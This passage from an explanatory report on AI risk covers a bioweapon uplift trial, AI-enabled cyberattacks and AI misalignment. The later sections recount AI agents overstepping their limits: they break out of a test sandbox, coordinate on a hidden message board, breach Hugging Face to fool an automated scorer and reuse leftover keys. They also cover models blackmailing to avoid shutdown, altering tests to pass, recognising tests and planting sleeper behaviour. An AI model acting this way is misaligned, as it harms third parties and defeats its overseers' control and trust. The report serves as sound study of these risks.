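The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant across all participants. In a task that involved growing cells, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of those without AI, and they finished about six days sooner. The AI group also had higher success rates on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

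Hong and colleagues then combined the data from all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI would make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI was a hindrance, to 2.62. They planned this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Its rough upper limit still makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models tripled a typical novice's chances.

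The trial was too small to rule out an important effect on the full sequence. The researchers had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish, but so few people did that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The participants' behavior helps explain why the AI did not help more. Models often gave wrong answers in one of the more analytical tasks, and novices may not have known enough to spot the errors. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single language model, which makes sense for skills that are easier to learn by watching someone. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the other group became more convinced that it would have helped. Participants who used AI more did no better in the cell-growing task, the only one with enough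 successes for a comparison.

### The levels OpenAI and Anthropic assigned

While the trial was being planned and carried out, two of the companies whose models it used were raising their assessments of biological risk. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which had stricter protections than it had used before. The relevant threshold was the ability to "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific or technical background in obtaining, making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic made its decision partly because Claude Opus 4 clearly outperformed an earlier model on some proxy tasks, which stand in for parts of the real work.

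Anthropic did not claim that the model had crossed the threshold. In *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, Anthropic described the step as erring on the side of caution and said it might remove the protections if further tests showed they weren't needed.

OpenAI calls its equivalent level "High". A model reaches it in biology if it could meaningfully help novices with basic relevant training create biological or chemical threats, BGR reported in June 2025. At that time, OpenAI placed o3, one of its most advanced models, below the threshold. A month later, ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer, became the first OpenAI product rated High, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025). In August, OpenAI also rated GPT-5's reasoning model High, according to the *GPT-5 System Card*.

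*ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* points out that ChatGPT agent and o3 performed similarly on OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI nonetheless treated ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology, which it had not done with o3. In the *ChatGPT agent System Card*, the company called this decision precautionary and acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

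These decisions changed the companies' case for releasing their models. OpenAI could previously argue that its models were not capable enough to be dangerous in this way, but after July 2025 its argument depended on safeguards that stop people from using the capability. The trial is especially relevant to what might happen if those safeguards failed, because the participants used models without safety classifiers.

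### Why the evidence points in different directions

The trial included some of the systems covered by the risk levels. Participants could use Claude Opus 4 for all eight weeks and GPT-5 for about the last two. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4 needed stronger protections against helping people make weapons, yet novices with access to it were no more likely to finish the main sequence than those without it.

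Both findings could be right, because researchers claim an effect only if the evidence for it is strong, while a cautious company acts unless the evidence against it is strong. If AI makes a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a task, a small trial will usually fail to detect the effect, and a company will be unable to rule it out. The thresholds also depend on words such as "significantly" and "meaningful", and experts have not agreed on how much help those words imply.

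The companies also relied heavily on tests of what a model can do, while the trial measured what people achieved using one. Experts write many of the test questions in precise technical language. A novice may ask a vaguer question, get a worse answer and not notice. The same model may therefore be much more useful to someone with training, so the trial provides little evidence about the expert groups that concerned CNAS.

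The trial measured average performance, but governments also have to worry about unusually capable attackers. Participants had about 156 hours in the laboratory, roughly four weeks of full-time work, and were not allowed to study at home. A determined attacker could spend a year on the problem, work with others and get better at using AI. On the other hand, the researchers split the work into separate, sometimes simplified tasks and gave everyone a fully equipped laboratory and the necessary materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain without being caught. The 5 percent completion rate therefore does not estimate how many novices could make a weapon.

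Even modest help from AI could matter if it also encouraged more people to try. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people attempt an attack without AI and 1 percent succeed. If AI raises the success rate to 1.4 percent and doubles the number of attempts, the expected number of successful attacks rises from 1 to 2.8. In the trial, people with AI started more of the tasks, which gives some reason to consider this possibility. But they were paid volunteers doing lawful work, so the trial can't show whether AI would encourage a terrorist.

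For mid-2025 models, the trial broadly supports CNAS's judgment that AI offered novices limited help, but it is weaker evidence about late-2026 models. The Atlantic Council cites other controlled trials in which people with modest scientific backgrounds produced significantly stronger results. If those trials tested written plans, their results would be compatible with a null result in the laboratory. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience argues that AI is already crossing critical thresholds in biology. The two to three years in Amodei's warning ended in July 2026, and the trial covers only the first two.

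Repeating the study with current models would be the most direct way to find out how much has changed, but the new study would have to be much larger. If 6.6 percent of people can finish without AI, researchers would need roughly 250 to 300 participants in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate with AI.

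## AI-enabled cyberattacks

An AI agent could in principle carry out an entire cyberattack, because the attack takes place almost entirely on computers, whereas a novice who gets laboratory advice from an AI model still has to do the work by hand. In *Tipping the Scales*, Withers (2025) examines how such agents would affect the offense-defense balance, the relative ease of attacking and defending. He treats this balance mainly as a ratio between the resources each side needs to succeed. The ratio depends on who is attacking whom, so a bank and a small-town hospital can have very different odds against the same hackers.

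The report describes causal pathways without giving dates or probabilities. Withers gives more space to the argument that AI favors attackers than to the argument that it favors defenders, because a shift toward attackers would be so destabilizing. He says the extra space does not necessarily mean that the evidence for that argument is stronger.

### Who gains from AI

Attackers start with an advantage because most modern software has more flaws than anyone can find and fix, and an intruder may need only one. The size of this advantage remains disputed. CSET's *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) collected nine arguments from earlier research that cyber conflict favors attackers and nine that it favors defenders.

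Withers thinks AI has so far helped defenders more than attackers. Security companies have long used machine learning to spot malicious software and to watch networks too large for people to monitor. Defenders can also pool their data, which attackers who work in secret usually can't do. The biggest early effect of chatbots, however, was to help attackers write convincing fraudulent messages, and defenders were slower to benefit. In a 2024 pilot study, the US cybersecurity agency CISA found that AI tools for finding software flaws sometimes added so little that they might not justify the time analysts spent learning them.

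Withers's appendix divides an attack into 14 stages, from gathering information about a target to stealing data or disrupting systems. It divides defense into prevention, detection, response and recovery, and active defense, such as setting up decoys to study intruders. AI could help with all of these, but speeding up one stage may do little for the whole operation. For example, the final step of an attack already runs at machine speed, but a sophisticated attack can take months of preparation and thousands of hours of skilled work.

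Suppose, with invented numbers, that an operation takes 100 days and AI does 90 days' worth of the work almost instantly. The operation still takes 10 days because people have to do the rest. If AI could do that part too, the whole attack might take an hour. This is why Withers expects the largest change to come when AI can handle the last and hardest steps.

### Three conditions that would favor attackers

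The first condition is that the best AI becomes expensive to run. Ordinary security software costs almost nothing to run on one more computer, but advanced models cost more the longer they work, and often do better with more time. If a thorough search for flaws cost $10,000 per system, a company with 1,000 systems would pay $10 million to check them all, while an attacker could check just 20 of them for $200,000. Withers acknowledges that the price of any given level of AI ability has fallen at least tenfold a year, so the problem would mainly concern the newest models.

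The argument is weaker for widely used software. If all 1,000 systems run the same program, its maker can search it for flaws once and send everyone the fix. The argument is stronger for how each company connects and configures its own computers, because nobody else will check that.

Full automation, the second condition, would make attacks faster. It would also make them harder to detect, because defenders often discover intruders by noticing their communication with the people directing them. In September 2025, Withers still considered an "autonomous hacker" speculative. AI agents then tended to lose focus or repeat themselves during long tasks.

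The third condition is that AI stays unreliable. A company that lets a faulty system disconnect its computers can shut down its own business, while a criminal whose tool fails can try another victim. Defenders face a similar problem with security updates. Attackers can learn about a flaw from the update that repairs it, so a company has reason to install updates immediately. But a bad update can cause widespread failures, as one from the security company CrowdStrike did in July 2024. Unreliable AI is less helpful to a spy, who may lose months of access through one conspicuous mistake.

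### The crisis Withers fears

Cyberattacks played a fairly modest role in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, though many experts had expected them to be decisive. Withers thinks this is partly because they are slow to prepare. A military has to break into the right systems long before it knows exactly when it will need them, and much of that work turns out to be useless.

With fully automated attacks, a government could choose its targets as an invasion began and disable them within hours, which would make a surprise attack look more attractive. A country without automated defenses could suffer irreversible damage before its diplomats could arrange a call. If both countries automated their defenses and let them strike back, the fighting could move too fast for officials to stop, as in the pathways to accidental war.

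How much automated hacking would change a war depends on why Russia's cyberattacks achieved so little. If labor was the main limit, automation would remove that limit. If missiles were a better way to destroy a power station, or Ukrainian engineers were good at restoring service, faster hacking would matter less.

Withers makes seven recommendations to the US government:

- raise the standard of ordinary cybersecurity through government purchasing and accountability for failures
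- fund AI research that helps defenders more than attackers, including tools that repair widely used open-source code
- give CAISI stable funding, and give a government body the legal authority to test frontier models
- pay for better enforcement of export controls on AI chips
- clarify when developers are liable for large-scale cyber harm
- help AI companies protect their models from theft
- promote international norms on responsibility for automated attacks

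The first would be worthwhile however AI develops. In 2007 the nonprofit MITRE listed 13 "unforgivable" software flaws that were well known and easy to detect, and most of them are still common. Better AI alone won't fix them if software companies have too little reason to act on what they already know. Withers also suggests releasing the most powerful tools in phases, so that defenders of critical software can use them before everyone else.

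### The espionage campaign of 2025

About a week before CNAS published the report, Anthropic detected hackers using its model Claude to spy on companies and governments. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, attributes the spying to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers targeted about 30 organizations and broke into a few.

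The hackers chose the targets and deceived Claude about the purpose of the work. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, from exploring networks to sorting stolen data. The hackers approved the most important steps, including the move from research to attack and the choice of which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

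If the percentages reflect labor, the same team could run five to ten times as many operations. This falls short of the full automation Withers described, because each operation still had to wait for a person. Claude also exaggerated its findings and occasionally invented them, for example by claiming to have passwords that did not work. The hackers could tolerate these errors, as Withers would expect, but had to spend time checking the results.

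This account relies entirely on Anthropic's own report, which names no victims, includes no technical evidence that outside investigators could check, and promotes Claude as a tool for defenders. The central claim became more plausible in 2026, when a government laboratory found that newer models could carry out long attacks in simulation.

### Simulated attacks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The AI starts with access to the network and tries to steal data from a protected database. The attack takes 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones. The AI can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to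 complete the attack.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the simulation. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second simulation, of an industrial control system, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

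Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement precisely. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, their results would still differ by as much as 3 versus 6 successes more than a third of the time by chance. But even a few completions show that the model can do the task. An attacker with a 30 percent chance of success per attempt has about an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, provided the attempts are independent and nobody notices the failures.

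The simulated network had no active defenders, lacked common security tools, and imposed no penalty for setting off alarms, so an attack that succeeded there might be detected at a real company. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once it was inside them, but could not say whether it would succeed against good defenses. AISI planned to build defended networks for later tests, but had listed no results from them on its blog by late October 2026. It had also reported finding cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability, so some scores may reflect shortcuts in the test more than hacking skill.

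### How fast the models are improving

AISI also estimates the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete on their own 80 percent of the time, measured by how long each task would take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months, which amounts to a nearly sixfold increase each year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, although AISI did not know whether they marked the start of a faster trend.

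The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. The newest results are harder to interpret because only six tasks were eight hours or longer and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test was too easy to show its limit. Human experts had completed and timed just over a third of the tasks, and AISI relied on expert estimates of how long the rest would take. The tasks also test separate skills, so a model that can complete tasks twice as long won't necessarily carry out twice as many successful attacks.

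OpenAI's assessments changed just as quickly. In August 2025, as Withers noted, the company concluded that GPT-5's test results did not show a significant cyber risk. On September 1, 2026, it classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. The 2025 version of that framework reserved the level for models that could, among other things, attack well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI limited Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. The classification covers well-defended systems, which AISI's simulations lacked, but it is OpenAI's judgment of what Astra could do and does not mean that anyone had used it to cause such harm.

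### Harm and defense outside the laboratory

Criminals and spies have continued to use AI in real attacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to CyberScoop, these included a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organizations, and Anthropic claims AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers once had over lone criminals. An earlier Anthropic study of 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse similarly found that the most dangerous users now stood out for how they organized AI's work rather than for their technical skill.

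These cases show that AI-assisted attacks are happening, but not how much damage AI has added. Some of the attackers would probably have broken into the same organizations without AI. Anthropic can describe only the misuse of its own models that it catches, and it wrote in its September report that these were the most notable cases, not typical misuse, according to WDBO. The break-in at Hugging Face that summer was different because OpenAI's agents began it without instruction.

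Skeptics point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several cyber tests and that its release did not cause a catastrophe, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* notes. This is good evidence that releasing such a model does not quickly lead to disaster, but weaker evidence against gradual harm, because companies may not discover a break-in for months and attackers need time to learn new tools.

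AISI reports that defenders have also made significant advances in finding software flaws with recent models, and its own engineers have used AI to look for weaknesses in their research platform. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the security company XBOW found Mythos Preview strong at analyzing source code. When Anthropic announced the model, it also launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software, much like the phased release Withers had proposed.

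Most of this evidence is about finding flaws, which protects nobody until someone writes a fix and users install it. A large software company can fix its systems within days, but a hospital with old equipment may take months or never do it. AI could therefore make the best-defended organizations safer and the others more exposed. The National Academies warned that AI capability was advancing faster than the means of securing it, as happened with the early internet.

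### How Withers's expectations have fared

Automation came sooner than he expected. He based his outlook on a study by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, which found that the length of software tasks models could complete doubled about every seven months. Using METR's later data, AISI calculates that this length has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. Within seven months of the report, a model had completed a long simulated attack from start to finish. The "autonomous hacker" is no longer speculative when it already has access to a weakly defended network. It is still unclear from the public evidence whether one can get through strong defenses without help.

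The prediction about cost has only partly held up. Models do better with larger budgets, and AISI expects them to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, but these budgets are small by corporate standards. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the price of a full run on its simulated networks at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At $85 each, checking 1,000 networks of that size once would cost a company $85,000. None of these models is as capable as Mythos Preview, and a more capable model might cost much more. For now, a shortage of people to fix the flaws seems a more likely obstacle than the cost of finding them.

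Nobody can yet test the prediction about war, because no country is known to have supported an invasion with fully automated cyberattacks. It is also unclear whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. CNAS introduced a December 2025 interview, *Caleb Withers on the Cybersecurity Frontier in the Age of AI*, as a discussion of how frontier models "shift the balance in favor of attackers". The report says only that they might, and the evidence since then supports the more cautious wording. To settle the question, researchers would have to compare the damage AI helps attackers do with the damage it helps defenders prevent, and prevented attacks are hard to count.

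Withers was right that open-weight models would trail the frontier by only months. AISI found that GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model it had tested by July 2026, was 4 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released during most of 2025. If Mythos Preview kept the same lead, an open model would match it between August and November 2026, though AISI cautions that the past gap may not predict the next one. This limits the benefit of phased release, because defenders who have not repaired their systems lose their head start once an open model catches up.

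## AI systems that act against their operators' intent

CNAS's 2024 primer listed loss of control and misalignment among many technical failures. By March 2026, CNAS had published *Off Target*, a working paper on misalignment by Caleb Withers, Jay Kim and Ethan Chiu. Four months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which gave CNAS researchers a real case to write about.

Withers, Kim and Chiu say the main limit on using earlier models was that they were too weak to plan a military operation or run a cyberattack alone. They expect trust to become the main limit as models improve. Since late 2024, much of the progress in AI has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model earns a reward for completing a task. This strengthens any behavior that earns the reward, including cheating that nobody notices.

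In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon accepted "imperfect alignment" as a smaller risk than moving too slowly. Withers, Kim and Chiu call the urgency appropriate, but argue that the advantage will go to the country that can rely on the systems it deploys. They support this with causal pathways and laboratory experiments, but do not estimate how likely a misaligned system is to cause a disaster.

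### Misalignment, software errors and sabotage

CNAS uses the Patriot missile system as its example of ordinary software error. In 1991, a timing fault let a missile through, and in 2003, Patriots shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three allied service members. The military responded to such failures with decades of investment in testing. This has worked reasonably well for conventional software, because engineers can trace the rules a program follows. But a neural network's behavior comes from as many as trillions of numbers learned in training, so engineers can't find the faulty line and correct it.

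That is true of every large neural network, including those that behave well. A misaligned one has three further problems:

- **Improvement can make it worse.** If a targeting system has learned to pick the wrong targets, a better version may find more of them.
- **It can pass its tests.** The wrong objective may produce the right behavior until conditions change.
- **Its errors can add up.** An imperfect logistics program wastes some supplies, but a misaligned one may keep working toward the wrong result and resist correction.

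An enemy could also plant a harmful behavior in a model. The result might look the same as misalignment, and many of the same tools could detect both. But misalignment can arise without an enemy, so a military could vet every supplier and employee and still end up with a system that had learned the wrong objective.

The paper describes three forms of misalignment, including reward hacking and goal misgeneralization. In reward hacking, also called specification gaming, a system finds an unintended way to earn its reward. Researchers once trained a robotic arm to grasp objects by having people judge its attempts through a camera, and the arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it. In goal misgeneralization, the reward is correct but the system learns a different goal that happened to earn it during training, as the agent in the coin game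 did. The arm's developers needed a better way to judge success, and the game's developers needed to move the coin around during training.

Deceptive misalignment is the most serious form, because the system can recognize that its objective differs from the intended one and hide the difference. The arm and the game agent had no concept of deception, but language models learn about it from the human writing they train on.

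### The evidence in *Off Target*

In experiments that Anthropic published in June 2025, researchers gave leading models access to email at a fictional company. In one test, a model could avoid being decommissioned by blackmailing an executive who was having an affair, and the models regularly did so. Critics called the tests unrealistic, and Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that so many convenient cues would rarely occur together in real life. CNAS accepts this and notes that misbehavior has been milder in actual use. Still, a model that fails in a contrived situation might also fail in an ordinary one, which limits what developers can promise about its behavior.

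Tests can also make models look safer than they are. On some alignment tests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated that it might be in a test more than 80 percent of the time, compared with less than 10 percent for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more. A good score is therefore weaker evidence of how a model will behave in use if the model can recognize tests.

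Other evidence comes from more ordinary work. In conversations meant to represent real use, responses from OpenAI's GPT-5 sometimes included invented facts and citations, or false reports of what it had done, that its own reasoning contradicted. Sonnet 4.5 occasionally altered software tests to make failed code appear to work, even after instructions not to. These cases are more useful than the blackmail cases to an intelligence agency, which needs to know whether an analyst's AI assistant will make up a source.

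In the "sleeper agent" experiment, Anthropic researchers trained models to behave normally until they encountered a trigger. The models passed standard safety tests, and further safety training did not remove the hidden behavior. Because the researchers trained the behavior in, the experiment is better evidence about sabotage than about misalignment. It does not show that a model is likely to develop such a flaw by itself.

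Anthropic's later work on reward hacking comes closer to showing that. Models that learned to cheat in training also became more prone to deception and sabotage in unrelated tasks. Standard safety training made them look aligned in situations similar to that training, but not in others. When researchers told the models during training that cheating was acceptable, the wider misbehavior did not develop. This suggests that what a model learns from cheating depends partly on whether cheating is presented as forbidden during training.

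OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 were unusually prone to reward hacking, but both companies later released more capable models that misbehaved less. Withers, Kim and Chiu therefore say only that misalignment *may* grow worse as systems improve.

### The most dangerous uses

CNAS singles out two uses of AI because mistakes might be impossible to reverse. One is cyber operations. A model with strong hacking skills might copy itself to outside computers and run independently, which researchers call self-exfiltration. Its operators could then no longer switch it off or retrain it. National security agencies may face this problem early, since they are the most likely to deploy models with advanced offensive skills.

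The other is AI research itself. Models already write training code, produce training data and help evaluate their successors. A misaligned model could pass on its own tendencies to the next model or overlook a problem in it. If nobody noticed, the fault could continue into much more capable systems.

War would also make misalignment more likely to surface, because the system would face situations it wasn't trained for and enemies trying to confuse it. The usual goals of alignment also suit military work poorly. Companies mostly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, while a military model may have to keep secrets, deceive an enemy and assist in the use of force. It would have to deceive the enemy without learning to deceive its own officers. Withers, Kim and Chiu point out that armed forces demand the same of people. But a commander usually has years of experience with human subordinates,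 and far less with a model that may have been released a month ago.

### How OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of hidden data, called a flag. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI gave the following sequence of events on August 26 in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report.

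| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | During training, an agent leaves a note on a shared software service, asking other agents for a missing file. |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet without permission. An OpenAI team notices some of this activity. |
| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to agents that are using the service as a message board. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
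| July 4–7 | Heavy agent traffic brings down the service. OpenAI replaces it, which erases the messages, and resumes testing. |
| July 8 | Agents set up a new message board. |
| July 10 | An agent finds Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and shares them. |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems, until Hugging Face locks them out. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the breach. |
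| July 19–21 | A security alert leads OpenAI to agents inside its own network. It connects them to the breach on July 20 and says so publicly the next day. |

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board in five days. About 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released.

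The agents divided up the work. One of them issued about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Some assignments put the recipient's own task at risk. Agents that had nearly used up their computing budgets ran experiments that might end their runs, so that others could learn from the results. Hundreds of agents could therefore try things that a single agent, however capable, could not.

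According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours they went from a foothold on one server to administrative access across several groups of servers. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

Much of the attack ended early on July 12, when a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Nobody has explained why, but Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably shut them down. The agents still depended on OpenAI's computers, so the company could have stopped them at any time if it had known what they were doing. This makes the incident a milder loss of control than self-exfiltration, in which switching off the original computers would not help.

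Apollo Research, which studies deceptive AI, has proposed a three-level scale for such events in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025). "Deviation" causes harm that is relatively easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control causes great damage that people can contain only with difficulty, and "strict" loss of control causes human extinction. The Hugging Face breach fits the first level because it was contained within days, though the agents' access could have allowed much worse harm.

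### CNAS's warning shot and the later reports

Ruby Scanlon and Janet Egan published CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) on July 27, six days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach. They argued that misalignment had moved "from theory to reality" and that the next failure might do far more damage. They also thought the public was seeing only some failures, because companies face less pressure to disclose incidents that harm nobody else. They therefore proposed more alignment research, oversight of unreleased models, mandatory incident reports and more money for CAISI.

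OpenAI itself used the phrase "warning shot" a month later. The August reports support the main argument but change the account of the incident in four ways.

The most important change is to the motive. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Scanlon and Egan, following OpenAI's first statement, had written that the agents went there to find the answers to the test. But Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could produce the flags within hours of setting up the board. The agents had also read the published paper on ExploitGym, and their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. As Cotra told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026), the agents kept coordinating even after they had the answers.

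OpenAI had never turned on the check the agents were trying to defeat, so they could have submitted their flags on the first evening and passed.

Looking for answers was still a common motive. The investigators' software found that, of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 were looking for information about the scorer or access to it, 89 were looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts, and many were looking for both. OpenAI's technical report still describes the aim as finding solutions, while its shorter summary also mentions the scorer. The difference matters in practice because hiding the answer key alone would not have removed the agents' main reason for attacking.

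The second change concerns what OpenAI knew. Scanlon and Egan wrote that the company apparently did not learn that its models had escaped until about a week later, when Hugging Face described the attack. OpenAI did take until July 20 to connect its agents with the breach, but Hugging Face's announcement did not lead it to the connection. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face only as a customer worried about its own data. It found the connection after an alert on its own network two days later. Some of its staff had also seen agents with forbidden internet access in May, well before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs or failed to act on them. Part of the problem was that people who had seen the warnings did not get them to the people who could stop the tests.

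Third, Scanlon and Egan described the unreleased model as more capable than anything OpenAI had released. OpenAI later said the model was "comparable in scale" to GPT-5.6 Sol and that its training had emphasized persistence and teamwork. This suggests that the training mattered more than a large lead in general ability, although Scanlon and Egan may still be right, since models of the same size can differ in capability. Other companies could train models in the same way.

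The fourth change concerns the damage. CNAS relied on Hugging Face's early statement that the agents had reached limited datasets and credentials. OpenAI later disclosed the stolen code and the administrative access.

The reasoning published in August shows that many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task. One called it "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. This corrects an early press account in Fortune (2026), which suggested that the models may not have considered their work cheating and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

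OpenAI chose the dates that the METR and Redwood investigation covered and could remove confidential information, although the investigators say that nothing important to their conclusions was lost, except where they note it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits. They could not read over a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyze them. They acknowledge that they might not have noticed if it had misled them. Withers, Kim and Chiu described a similar danger in March, in which people depend on one AI system to judge another.

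### The other incidents of 2026

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also reported escapes that summer, so the problem is not limited to one company's models or test setup. Wijk and colleagues mention that agents from other companies had also built improvised message boards.

OpenAI's technical report describes other incidents. On May 26, agents doing unrelated work used six exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face and set up a small program there to relay internet traffic. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this to the July breach, but its agents had misused Hugging Face accounts more than six weeks before it.

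On July 19, agents running on a different unreleased model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access to an OpenAI system. The model came from the same family as Astra, which OpenAI was preparing to release. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that OpenAI said Astra was not involved, and that incidents at the UK's AISI and the security company Irregular were separate. The episode shows how one model's misconduct can help another even without passing through the training data, the route *Off Target* had warned about.

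CNAS also repeated a Reuters report that an OpenAI agent had left notes telling future versions of itself how to get free of the company's restrictions. The August reports suggest a possible explanation less dramatic than an escape plan, because agents had for months been leaving one another notes on how to get around restrictions, mostly to finish their tasks. OpenAI has not said whether these were the notes Reuters described.

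CNAS cites METR's finding that at least one in six of frontier models' successes on its hardest tasks involved cheating. Most cheating never reaches another company's computers, so the breach looks like an extreme case of common behavior. The finding does not show how often such behavior becomes dangerous.

### A badly designed test or a misaligned model?

One explanation is that OpenAI set up its tests badly. OpenAI describes the breach as an "outlier scenario" that required several unusual conditions at once. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way. Those 198 tasks made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents with unsolvable tasks and enough budget to run for days had plenty of time to look for ways to cheat.

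The tests also lacked the protections that OpenAI's customers get. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that its standard instructions and software could make agents more than 100 times less likely to break into computer systems outside their task. This is good evidence that an ordinary chatbot is less dangerous than the breach suggests, but it is less reassuring about tests with tens of thousands of agents. A hundredfold reduction would still leave about seven of 700 attackers, and it took only one agent to find the first way into Hugging Face's servers and a few more to spread it.

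A bad test explains why the agents had a reason and an opportunity to cheat, but not why so many attacked another company after recognizing that this was outside their task. Their instructions limited them to the intended flaw. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 percent joined it. Others refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical" and left. Because agents of the same kind behaved differently in the same test, the test did not force them to attack.

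Pressure from other agents also contributed. One agent stopped because it recognized that it should not harm a real company's systems. Another agent then posted a message telling it to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorization. OpenAI had trained the model to cooperate with other agents, but apparently not to question whether they had the authority to give it orders.

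The training record is the best evidence for misalignment. OpenAI found that agents probed forbidden systems more often as a training run that contributed to the main model progressed, and that some of this behavior earned rewards. In one case, the task was to publish a post with a particular time on a test website, but the site had no way to set the time. Although nobody had asked it to hack anything, the agent took control of the underlying computer, changed the time and received its reward. Agents also first wrote notes to each other during ordinary tasks with missing files, two months before the breach.

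Stix and colleagues distinguish misalignment from "pure malfunctions", in which a system fails without pursuing an unintended objective. The Patriot's timing error was a malfunction, and so were the impossible tasks in ExploitGym. The agents worked very well, but they were trying to get a passing score, while OpenAI wanted to find out whether they could solve the tasks. This is reward hacking as *Off Target* defines it, and the agents probably learned it partly from faulty tasks in training.

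There is less evidence of deceptive systems. At least a fifth of the agents the investigators studied showed interest in falsifying the records of their work, and some did so on a small scale. But in the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, and OpenAI found little sign that they were trying to fool people. The agents also discussed their plans openly in their reasoning, which a model hiding its objectives from its developers would have reason to avoid.

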